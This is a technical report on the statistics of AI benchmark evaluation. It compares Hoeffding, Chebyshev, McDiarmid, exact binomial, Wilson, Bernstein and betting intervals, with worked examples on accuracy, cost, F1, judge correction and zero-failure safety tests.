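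If the evaluator knows nothing about how the grades depend on each other, they can still apply the lemma to the measured score as a single quantity with range b − a. The bound becomes 2exp(−2t²/(b − a)²), which does not depend on n. For right-or-wrong grades at δ = 0.05, the half-width is 136 percentage points, so the interval excludes no possible score. It is this wide because the bound must hold even if the benchmark consists of 500 copies of one question. A limit on the covariances is enough to extend Chebyshev's inequality to dependent grades, but Hoeffding's inequality needs information about how all the grades behave jointly.

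### The basic cost of an evaluation

The required number of questions depends only on the range, the half-width and the failure probability, so theorists use it as a standard sample size for estimating a score. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, states that a number of fresh samples proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate any score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with failure probability δ. Talwar leaves the constant unspecified and in a later lemma uses a weaker exponent, −ε²n/2, which requires four times as many samples as Hoeffding's −2ε²n. Constant factors don't matter in a theory about rates of growth, but someone planning a benchmark should use Hoeffding's constant.

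Talwar then considers what happens if the test questions may have been in the model's training data. A model that has memorized them can answer them all correctly and still fail on everything else, so its grades are no evidence of how it would do on unseen questions. If the evaluator sees only the model's outputs on those questions, accurate evaluation is possible only when a limited number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the population. A transit agency's chatbot might come close to meeting this condition, since many passengers ask the same things. If k distinct inputs account for nearly all the queries, the number of samples required in the worst case grows roughly as k/ε² instead of 1/ε². For a chatbot with 1,000 common queries, that is on the order of a thousand times as many samples as testing with fresh questions would require.

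## Which scores are bounded, and what can be done when they are not?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a metric only if the grade on one question has a lowest and a highest possible value.

| Metric | Possible grades on one question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| F1, calculated for each answer separately | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Rubric marks out of 10 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| Pass@k | 0 to 1 | 1 |
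| Log loss | 0 upwards | no limit |
| Tokens, cost or completion time | 0 upwards | no limit |

F1 combines precision, the share of returned items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the model returned. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

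### Why the largest observed value is not a limit

A new run can use more tokens than any run in the data, so the largest observed count is not a guaranteed upper bound on token use. In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (2026), where coding agents optimized hardware designs, the median run used 5.82 million tokens and 90% of runs used no more than 13.39 million, but the largest used 45.33 million. Six independent runs like these would have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of all staying at or below 13.39 million. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. If token counts are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the largest of 1,000 is as likely to be in the second 500 as in the first, so after any 500 runs, the next 500 have an even chance of exceeding the maximum so far.

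Costs also vary between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive runs of a coding problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that costs vary most on the problems with the highest average cost.

A limit that the testing software enforces does give Hoeffding's bound the range it needs. If the software stops every run at 50 million tokens, the half-width for 500 independent runs is 6.1% of 50 million, or 3 million tokens, which is large when the average run uses under 8 million.

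*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* computes one bounded and one unbounded statistic from the same data. It takes 5,120 pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to each. The sign statistic is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher value. Each pair contributes 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 1.9 percentage points. The margin statistic is the average difference between the two values. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, and a few rare tokens can make the difference very large, so the paper gives only a bootstrap interval for the margin, which is 0.35 ± 0.027 for the largest model tested. Hoeffding's inequality would give a half-width that small only if every possible margin lay within a range of about 1.4, which the scoring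 rule does not ensure.

### Rescaling a score

Multiplying a grade by a constant multiplies its range, and therefore the half-width, by the same constant. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right on average, and some benchmarks correct for this by reporting (X̄ − 0.25)/0.75. A right answer then counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/3, so the range is 4/3. In the running example, the score falls from 80% to 73.3% and the half-width grows from 6.1 to 8.1 points. No information is lost, because the correction only rescales the interval, but a half-width of 5 points on the corrected scale requires 1,312 questions instead of 738. The difference between two models' grades on one question runs from −1 to 1, a range of 2, as in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026).

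Correcting for an imperfect judge also stretches the scale. Many evaluators use a language model to decide whether answers are correct. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 20% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge accepts 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) of them on average. Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

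corrected score = (share accepted − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2).

If the judge accepts 380 of 500 answers, the corrected score is (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7, or 80%. Dividing by 0.7 also increases the half-width by 43%, from 6.1 to 8.7 points.

The divisor is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J, and it can be very small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for two judges grading two models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The estimates ranged from 0.67 for one judge-model combination in maths down to 0.09 in biology. At 0.09, the half-width for 500 answers would be about 65 points even if the evaluator knew both rates exactly.

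Evaluators have to estimate the rates from answers that people have also graded. Suppose the estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 come from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The normal half-width for the corrected score is then 8.9 points, compared with 5.3 if the rates were known, according to the variance formula of Lee and colleagues without their small-sample adjustments. It would still be 7.1 points with unlimited judged answers. Lee and colleagues reduce the error from estimating the rates by dividing the human grading unevenly. In this example, grading 150 correct and 50 wrong answers would cut the 7.1 points to 6.3.

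A distribution-free interval is much wider. The evaluator can apply Hoeffding's inequality separately to the share accepted, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, giving each a third of the 5% failure probability. By the union bound, all three intervals contain their true values with probability at least 95%. The corrected scores compatible with all three intervals range from 52% to 100%.

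In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove that, when the judge has graded many answers, a test with estimated rates fails to certify a good enough model more often than a test with known rates. They call this loss from estimating the rates the "Oracle Gap." They describe their limit on false certification as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem allows an extra error that vanishes only as the samples grow, so the guarantee is weaker than Hoeffding's.

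### Clipping

The simplest way to bound a score that has no upper limit is to clip it, recording every value above a cap as the cap. The interval is then valid for the average of the clipped scores, which may be far from the average of the original scores.

Suppose 90% of tasks cost $2, 9% cost $10 and 1% cost $200. The expected cost is $4.70. With a cap of $20, the expected clipped cost is only $2.90, because only $20 of each $200 task is counted. For 500 tasks, Hoeffding's half-width is 6.1% of $20, or $1.21, so an interval centered on $2.90 would end at $4.11, below the true expected cost. A cap of $200 would leave the expected cost unchanged, but the half-width would be $12.15.

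An evaluator who has an upper bound on the expected squared score can also bound how much clipping lowers the expected score. For a non-negative score x and a cap c, clipping removes at most x²/(4c), because (x − 2c)² is never negative. The expected score therefore falls by at most E[X²]/(4c). In the example, E[X²] is 412.6, and a cap of about $41 minimizes the sum of this bound and Hoeffding's half-width. The clipped average is then within $5.01 of the true expected cost with 95% confidence. With the same information, Chebyshev's inequality gives a narrower margin of ±$3.95 for the unclipped average. At 99.9% confidence, clipping gives the narrower margin, ±$6.00 with the best cap for that level, compared with ±$27.95 from Chebyshev.

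With this combination, halving the total error takes 16 times as many tasks, because a larger sample justifies a higher cap, which widens the range. Inequalities that use the variance of the clipped scores avoid most of this slowdown.

Sometimes the average clipped score is the right quantity to estimate. If a company will stop every run once it has spent $20, it will pay the average capped cost per run. Clipping is harder to defend for log loss. If the evaluator raises every probability below 0.001 to 0.001, the loss cannot exceed about 6.9. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of one in a billion would then get the same penalty as one that gave it one in a thousand, but log loss is used partly because it penalizes such overconfidence.

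### Median-of-means

The other repair keeps the original target but estimates it differently. We divide n independent scores into k blocks of m scores each, average each block, and report the median of these averages. One enormous score can then distort only the average of its own block.

Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that uses both of the inequalities in this report's title. If each score has variance σ², a block average has variance σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses the expected score by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the blocks do. On average at most a quarter of the blocks miss, so the share that miss would have to exceed its expected value by at least 1/4. Whether each block misses is a separate 0-or-1 outcome, so the one-sided Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of this to

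exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).

Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ) makes this equal to δ. Since m = n/k, the half-width is

2σ/√m = σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

Like Hoeffding's half-width, this one grows only with the square root of a logarithm as δ shrinks, but it does not require the scores to have a known range. Because the constant 32 is large, this half-width is smaller than Chebyshev's σ/√(nδ) only when 32δ ln(1/δ) is less than 1, which means a failure probability below about 0.6%. The table gives each half-width in standard errors.

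| Failure probability δ | Ordinary average, Chebyshev | Median-of-means | Catoni's estimator, 500 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 14.9 | 4.0 |

Part of the weakness comes from the proof. With three blocks, the median misses only if at least two block averages miss. If each misses with probability p, the probability that at least two do is 3p² − 2p³. When this exact formula replaces Hoeffding's bound, the median of three blocks has a narrower guarantee than Chebyshev's inequality gives the ordinary average whenever δ is below about 4%. At δ = 0.01, five blocks give 6.9 standard errors instead of 12.1. At the usual 95% level, the ordinary average still has the narrower guarantee.

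Catoni's 2010 estimator reduces the influence of extreme scores by passing each deviation through a function that grows only logarithmically. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, review its guarantee, which is close to that of an ordinary average on normally distributed data. The evaluator needs an upper limit on the variance to set up Catoni's estimator. Median-of-means can produce an estimate without that limit, but the evaluator still needs it to calculate an interval, because the half-width depends on σ. A 2022 estimator by Lee and Valiant matches Catoni's constant without requiring a known variance, but only in the limit of large samples.

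Median-of-means has other drawbacks for a published score. The estimate changes with the confidence level, because the number of blocks depends on δ, and with how the scores are assigned to blocks. In the cost example at 99.9% confidence, there are 56 blocks of about nine tasks, and most contain no $200 task. The median is usually about $2.90, the same as the expected cost with a $20 cap. The guarantee still holds because the half-width is $13.14, but the estimate, like clipping, leaves out most of the spending on rare tasks.

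The proof also requires every block average to have the same expected value. A fixed list of questions sorted by difficulty breaks that condition, even though Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities would still apply to its ordinary average. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) allows blocks with different expected values, but in that case it bounds the estimator's distance from its expected value, which may not be the target.

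### Scores that are not averages

Suppose a classifier flags harmful prompts, and the evaluator calculates a single F1 for the whole test set. With TP harmful prompts flagged, FN missed and FP harmless prompts flagged by mistake,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

This corpus-level F1 is a ratio of two totals, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly.

McDiarmid's inequality, published in 1989, covers any function f of independent inputs X₁, …, Xₙ, provided that no single input matters too much. If changing Xᵢ alone can never change f by more than cᵢ, then

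P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²).

For an average of grades with range b − a, changing one grade moves the average by at most (b − a)/n, so setting cᵢ = (b − a)/n gives Hoeffding's inequality. The proof, which is also similar, reveals the inputs one at a time and tracks how the expected value of f changes. Given the inputs already revealed, each change has an expected value of zero and lies within an interval of length cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds the expected value of its exponential, and these bounds multiply as before. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) presents the inequality as a prominent application of the martingale approach. A martingale is a sequence in which the expected next value, given the values so far, equals the current one.

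Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, work out the constants for AUC. This is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the classifier gives the harmful prompt the higher score, with ties counting half. With 250 prompts of each kind there are 62,500 pairs. Treating them as independent would give a half-width of 0.5 points, but each prompt appears in 250 of them. Changing one of m harmful prompts affects a fraction 1/m of the pairs, and changing one of n harmless prompts affects a fraction 1/n. The squared constants add up to 1/m + 1/n, so the half-width is

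√(ln(2/δ)(1/m + 1/n)/2),

or 12.1 points.

For F1, let P be the number of harmful prompts and treat it as fixed. A change to one harmful prompt has the largest effect when the classifier flags that prompt and nothing else. F1 is then 2/(P + 1), and it drops to zero if the classifier misses the prompt. A harmless prompt matters most when the classifier has flagged every harmful prompt correctly. One false alarm then lowers F1 from 1 to 2P/(2P + 1), a change of 1/(2P + 1). With 100 harmful and 400 harmless prompts,

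Σcᵢ² = 100 × (2/101)² + 400 × (1/201)² = 0.049,

and the 95% half-width is √(ln(40) × 0.049/2), or 30 points. The table gives the results for other mixes of 500 prompts.

| Harmful prompts out of 500 | AUC half-width | Corpus-level F1 half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.1 points | 17.6 points |
| 100 | 15.2 points | 30.1 points |
| 50 | 20.2 points | 47.2 points |
| 10 | 43.4 points | over 100 points |

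The constants become useless when a few inputs can control the result. *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (2013) concludes that the bound needs many inputs, each with little influence. If P is not fixed, the test set might contain only one harmful prompt, and changing that prompt could move F1 from 1 to 0. Every cᵢ is then 1, and the half-width exceeds 100 points regardless of the number of prompts. The same happens with a safety test that a model passes only by refusing all 500 harmful requests.

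McDiarmid's inequality bounds the distance between f and its expected value, which may differ from the population value. The two values are equal for AUC but generally not for F1, because the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values.

Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to F1 indirectly. Talwar argues that many properties of a model can be calculated from averages of per-example scores, and F1 is one of them. To test whether the population F1 equals some value τ, the evaluator gives each true positive 2 − 2τ points, each false positive or false negative −τ points, and each true negative zero. If the population F1 is τ, the expected number of points per example is zero. The points have range 2 − τ, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can plausibly be from zero. The evaluator tests every τ and keeps those for which the average is within this limit.

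Suppose the classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20 of the 400 harmless ones, for an F1 of 80%. The F1 values that pass the test run from 58.5% to 95.8%, whereas McDiarmid's inequality gives 50% to 100%. This method bounds the population F1 and doesn't require fixing P, but it doesn't help when the test set has very few harmful prompts. If the classifier catches eight of ten harmful prompts and wrongly flags two of the other 490, every value of F1 passes.

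An interval based on the normal approximation would be only about ±6 points for the classifier with 100 harmful prompts. In simulations of F1 with up to 100 examples, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, while Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated coverage.

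## How much wider are these bounds than they need to be?

When the questions are independent, an interval can have the same guarantee as Hoeffding's and be little more than half as wide. In the running example, with 400 of 500 answers correct, Chebyshev's inequality gives a half-width of 10 points (8 with a known variance of 0.16) and Hoeffding's gives 6.1. The normal approximation gives 3.5 points but has no guarantee. An exact calculation gives 3.6 points with the same guarantee as Hoeffding's.

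### Where the extra width comes from

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's half-width is 2.72 × 0.5/√n, and the normal half-width is 1.96 × σ/√n. The multiplier 2.72 is larger than 1.96 because Markov's inequality overstates the probability of a large miss, even when the variance is 1/4. The larger multiplier widens the interval by a factor of 1.39, which falls to 1.18 at 99.9% confidence.

The rest of the excess width comes from the variance. Hoeffding's bound has to hold for a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy, so the excess grows as accuracy approaches 100%.

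| Accuracy | Standard deviation of a grade | Hoeffding half-width ÷ normal half-width | Extra questions needed to match the normal half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.9 times as many |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.7 | 3 times as many |
| 95% | 0.22 | 3.2 | 10 times as many |
| 99% | 0.10 | 7.0 | 48 times as many |

### Exact and approximate intervals for right-or-wrong grades

Suppose the questions are independent draws from a population and the model attempts each one once. Every grade is then 1 with the same probability μ, even if some questions are much harder than others, because the evaluator does not know in advance which question will come up. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution:

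P(k correct) = C(n, k) μᵏ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses these probabilities directly. For each candidate value of μ, we calculate the probability of 400 or more correct answers and the probability of 400 or fewer. If either is below 2.5%, we discard the candidate. The values that remain run from 76.2% to 83.4%. This procedure discards the true μ with probability at most 5%, for any number of questions. The actual probability is usually lower, because the count of correct answers is a whole number, so its tail probabilities change in steps that usually skip 2.5%.

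The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but does not plug in an estimated variance. It consists of every μ that satisfies

|X̄ − μ| ≤ 1.96 √(μ(1 − μ)/n).

This method checks every μ, as we did with Chebyshev's inequality, but uses 1.96 in place of 4.47. It gives an interval of 76.3% to 83.3%. Because the variance depends on the candidate μ, the interval has a positive width even when every answer is correct. For 500 correct answers out of 500, it runs from 99.2% to 100%. The Agresti–Coull interval is similar. It adds about two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the ordinary normal formula.

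For a Bayesian interval, suppose all accuracies from 0 to 100% are equally plausible a priori. After 400 right and 100 wrong answers, the updated belief about μ is a Beta(401, 101) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 76.3% to 83.3%. To one decimal place, this matches the Wilson interval.

### Is the normal approximation good enough?

Miller recommends the normal interval for any evaluation with many questions and grades of finite variance. It requires only an average and a standard error, works for partial credit, and extends to correlated questions. Miller considers even the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. In one of Miller's fictional examples, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 maths questions. The normal interval has a half-width of 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 points for Hoeffding's.

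Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, whose coverage stayed close to the stated level at all four sizes.

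The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew accuracies from the uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated mostly good or mostly bad models instead, the Bayesian intervals lost some accuracy but generally did no worse than the normal intervals.

The two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions, but note that large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks with separately reported scores. They also decline to name a minimum sample size, which seems right because the number of wrong answers matters as much as the number of questions. A model with 80% accuracy gets about 100 of 500 questions wrong, and the normal interval covers the target about 95%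 of the time. At 99% accuracy, it gets about five wrong, and coverage falls to 87%. The same problem occurs with 5,000 questions at 99.9% accuracy. With 500 questions and 99% accuracy, the Wilson interval covers the target 96.2% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98.0%.

More recent simulations support replacing the normal interval on small benchmarks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested 12 accuracies between 2% and 98% with samples of up to 100 questions, repeating each setting 2,000 times.

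| 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting | Average full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The normal interval did badly here partly because many of the chosen accuracies were close to 0 or 100%. On small samples from real benchmark results, it averaged 90.6% coverage. Bootstrap intervals, which many evaluators use instead, did no better than normal intervals on the simulated right-or-wrong grades. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single model's accuracy.

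*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a slightly different conclusion from similar evidence. In its simulations, Wilson's coverage fell as low as 89% (with 11 questions and 95% accuracy), while Agresti–Coull's never fell below 92.5%. It favors Agresti–Coull but describes all three alternatives to the normal interval as reasonable, and the extra width of Clopper–Pearson as a modest drawback.

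Some recommendations of the Wilson interval overstate its coverage. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents that operate a computer, and describes its coverage as close to nominal even with three runs and success rates near 0 or 1. But if an agent succeeds 95% of the time, all three runs succeed with probability 86%, and every other outcome produces a Wilson interval that lies entirely below 95%. Coverage is therefore 86%.

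A larger sample only moves this weakness to a higher accuracy. Suppose a model fails on 0.035% of questions. A single failure in 500 puts the lower end of the Wilson interval for the failure rate just above 0.035%, so the interval covers the true rate only when there are no failures, which happens 84% of the time.

### The case for a guarantee

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice. That is a fair objection for an evaluator who reports hundreds of intervals and wants about 95% of them to contain the true accuracy. Good average coverage is less useful to someone deciding whether to release one particular model, because coverage falls below 95% at some accuracies and they don't know whether the model's accuracy is one of them.

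A guarantee also matters when other guarantees depend on it. *COIN* (2025) describes a system that answers a question only if its uncertainty is below a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate among its answers under a set limit. Guaranteeing that limit requires an upper bound on the error rate that holds for the sample at hand, which the system can compute with either Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding.

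For right-or-wrong grades, Clopper–Pearson is a better way to get a guarantee than Hoeffding. In the running example, its half-width is about 0.1 points larger than the normal approximation's, whereas Hoeffding's is 2.6 points larger. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* gives an example in which a model ranks 720 of 1,000 pairs of answers correctly. The paper reports Hoeffding's interval of 67.7% to 76.3% as a "conservative statement." The normal interval would be 69.2% to 74.8%, and Clopper–Pearson's is almost the same. Hoeffding's formula is still convenient for planning and for partial credit.

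### When a model never fails

Safety evaluations often produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.30%. The limit is approximately 3/n because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three," which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized in medicine in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites them for the warning that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

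After 1,000 trials with no failures, Hoeffding's upper limit on the failure rate is √(ln(20)/2000), or 3.9%, which is 13 times the exact limit of 0.3%. If the true failure rate is p, the inequality bounds the chance of seeing no failures in n trials by e^(−2np²), while the actual chance is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Because p² is then much smaller than p, Hoeffding's bound falls much more slowly than the actual chance as n grows.

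| Method, one-sided 95% limit | Limit after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| Cantelli, checking every p | 1.9% | about 19,000 |
| Hoeffding | 3.9% | about 1.5 million |

Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's here because the variance is tiny when failures are rare. Hoeffding's sharper inequality, which takes the expected value into account, gives an even tighter bound. With no failures, it simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ and so gives the exact limit of 0.30%. The familiar Hoeffding formula is looser because it gives up this precision to be simpler.

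Even with exact limits, most safety tests have too few prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts for provoking harmful answers, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. To keep that probability below 5%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. With no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the exact upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, compared with 5.4% from Hoeffding's inequality.

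Machine-learning researchers had exact limits long before language models. Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, applied them to six learning algorithms on 16 data sets. Four of the algorithms made no errors on 4,062 test examples of mushrooms, which gives an upper limit of 0.09% on each one's true error rate. The limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, because it is one end of a two-sided 95% interval. Hoeffding's limit at the same level would be 2.1%.

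The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on a model's harm rate is zero until at least one harmful output appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a major limitation for anyone trying to prove that a model sometimes produces harmful output. If the harm rate is 0.1%, it takes 693 samples to have an even chance of seeing a harmful output. One harmful output in 1,000 samples raises the lower limit of the two-sided interval to only 0.0025%.

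### Intervals that use the observed variance

The binomial calculation does not apply to partial credit, such as essay marks from 0 to 10. For these grades, the main way to tighten Hoeffding's bound is to replace the worst-case variance with a value closer to the true variance.

Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities use the variance when they limit the expected exponential, where Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range. For independent grades between 0 and 1 with a known variance σ², a two-sided version has the half-width

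t = σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + ln(2/δ)/(3n).

The first term is 2σ times Hoeffding's half-width. The second term accounts for rare, large deviations and shrinks much faster as n grows. In the running example, with the variance known to be 0.16, the terms are 4.9 and 0.2 points, for a total of 5.1.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, remove the need to know the variance. They prove that, with high probability, the true standard deviation exceeds the observed one by no more than an amount proportional to 1/√n. They then combine this limit with Bennett's inequality through the union bound. Splitting δ equally between the two directions gives

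t = √(2V ln(4/δ)/n) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance, with n − 1 in its denominator. This "empirical Bernstein" bound is a guarantee for any n of at least 2.

In the running example, this bound gives ±7.4 points, which is wider than Hoeffding's. The observed standard deviation is 0.4, but with 500 questions the upper limit on the true standard deviation is 0.53, which is above the maximum of 0.5 already set by the range of the scores. At 80% accuracy, the bound is narrower than Hoeffding's only above about 3,500 questions. It is tighter when the variance is small, with a half-width of 4.9 points if 475 of the 500 answers are correct and 2.0 points if all of them are.

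Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain narrower intervals by imagining a gambler. For each candidate value m of the target, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every grade before seeing it. A bet of size λ multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − m), with λ limited so that the money never becomes negative. If the target is m, each bet has an expected multiplier of 1. The gambler's expected final wealth is therefore 1 under any strategy, and by Markov's inequality the chance of finishing with 20 or more is at most 1/20. The 95% set contains every m for which the gambler finishes with less than 20.

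Suppose we want to test whether the population score is 75%, and we choose λ = 0.267 before the evaluation. Each right answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.067, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.8. After 400 right and 100 wrong answers, the gambler has about 33 units. If the population score were 75%, the probability of reaching this much money would be at most 1/33, or 3.0%, so we can reject 75% in favour of a higher score. Hoeffding's tighter inequality gives the same bound here.

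For a two-sided interval, the gambler puts half the money on scores above m and half on scores below it, so one half has to grow 40-fold. The gambler also uses the grades already seen to choose each λ, betting more when their variance is small. In the running example, this gives an interval of about 74.8% to 84.6% if right and wrong answers are spread evenly through the sequence of grades.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain that Hoeffding's proof corresponds to a similar game with worse odds. The multiplier in that game, exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8), has an expected value of at most 1 and usually below it. The gambler therefore tends to lose money even when m is correct, and rejects wrong values of m more slowly. Their betting intervals become narrower than Hoeffding's once the sample is large enough.

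Betting intervals require a known range of grades, and each grade must have the same expected value given the earlier ones. Independent draws from a population meet this condition, but grades on a fixed list of questions of varying difficulty do not. Hoeffding's inequality still covers some of these fixed-question scores. A betting interval also depends on the order of the questions, although averaging the gambler's wealth over many random orders removes most of this dependence. Its guarantee can hold even if the results are monitored continuously.

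The running example then compares as follows.

| Method | 95% interval for 400 of 500 | Half-width | Guaranteed at 500 questions? | Partial credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, worst-case variance | 70.0% to 90.0% | 10.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Chebyshev, variance 0.16 | 72.0% to 88.0% | 8.0 | Only if the variance is known | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72.6% to 87.4% | 7.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 73.9% to 86.1% | 6.1 | Yes | Yes |
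| Bernstein, variance 0.16 | 74.9% to 85.1% | 5.1 | Only if the variance is known | Yes |
| Betting | about 74.8% to 84.6% | 4.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hoeffding's tighter inequality | 74.9% to 84.6% | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 76.2% to 83.4% | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Wilson | 76.3% to 83.3% | 3.5 | No | No |
| Normal | 76.5% to 83.5% | 3.5 | No | Yes |

Betting has little advantage over Hoeffding's tighter inequality here, because right-or-wrong grades have the largest variance possible for their average. The advantage is much greater for grades that cluster. Suppose 500 essays receive marks out of 10, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The half-width is 0.61 marks for Hoeffding, 0.27 for empirical Bernstein and 0.04 for the normal interval. A betting interval would extend about 0.1 marks below the average and slightly less above it.

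### Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators often care less about a model's score than about whether it beats another model. If both models answer the same questions, we can subtract the second model's grade from the first's on each question and average the differences. A difference is 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if they tie. This range of 2 is twice that of a single grade, so Hoeffding's half-width for 500 questions doubles to 12.1 points.

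Suppose the models each score 80% and disagree on 50 of the 500 questions, with each model winning 25. The per-question differences have a variance of 0.1, so the normal half-width is 1.96 × √(0.1/500), or 2.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 5.0 points. Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" and recommends the paired calculation whenever question-level grades are available. Detecting a 2-point difference with a half-width of 2 points takes about 960 questions by the normal approximation, if the models disagree on 10% of them, and 18,445 by Hoeffding's inequality.

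Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider bound on the difference when both models answer the same questions. The half-width is 12.1 points with 500 shared questions, but would be 8.6 if each model answered a separate set of 500. The bound is wider because it has to cover the case where one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, and sharing questions would then increase the variance. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong, so sharing questions usually reduces the variance.

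Methods that respond to the observed disagreements keep a guarantee at a much lower cost.

| Method | Half-width with 50 disagreements in 500 |
|---|---|
| Chebyshev, worst-case variance | 20.0 points |
| Hoeffding | 12.1 points |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.3 points |
| Betting | about 4.0 points |
| Normal, paired | 2.8 points |

An exact version of McNemar's test is also available, and it needs no normal approximation. It ignores the questions on which the models tie. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. With 50 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 then happens less than 5% of the time, so the test can detect a lead of 16 questions, or 3.2 points.

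When the models never disagree, the normal interval shrinks to a single point. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the disagreement rate is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 500 questions this is 0.7%. Neither model can lead by more than the disagreement rate, so the same limit applies to the lead. Hoeffding's half-width is still 12.1 points, and the empirical Bernstein half-width is 4.1 points because that bound keeps a term that depends on the range.

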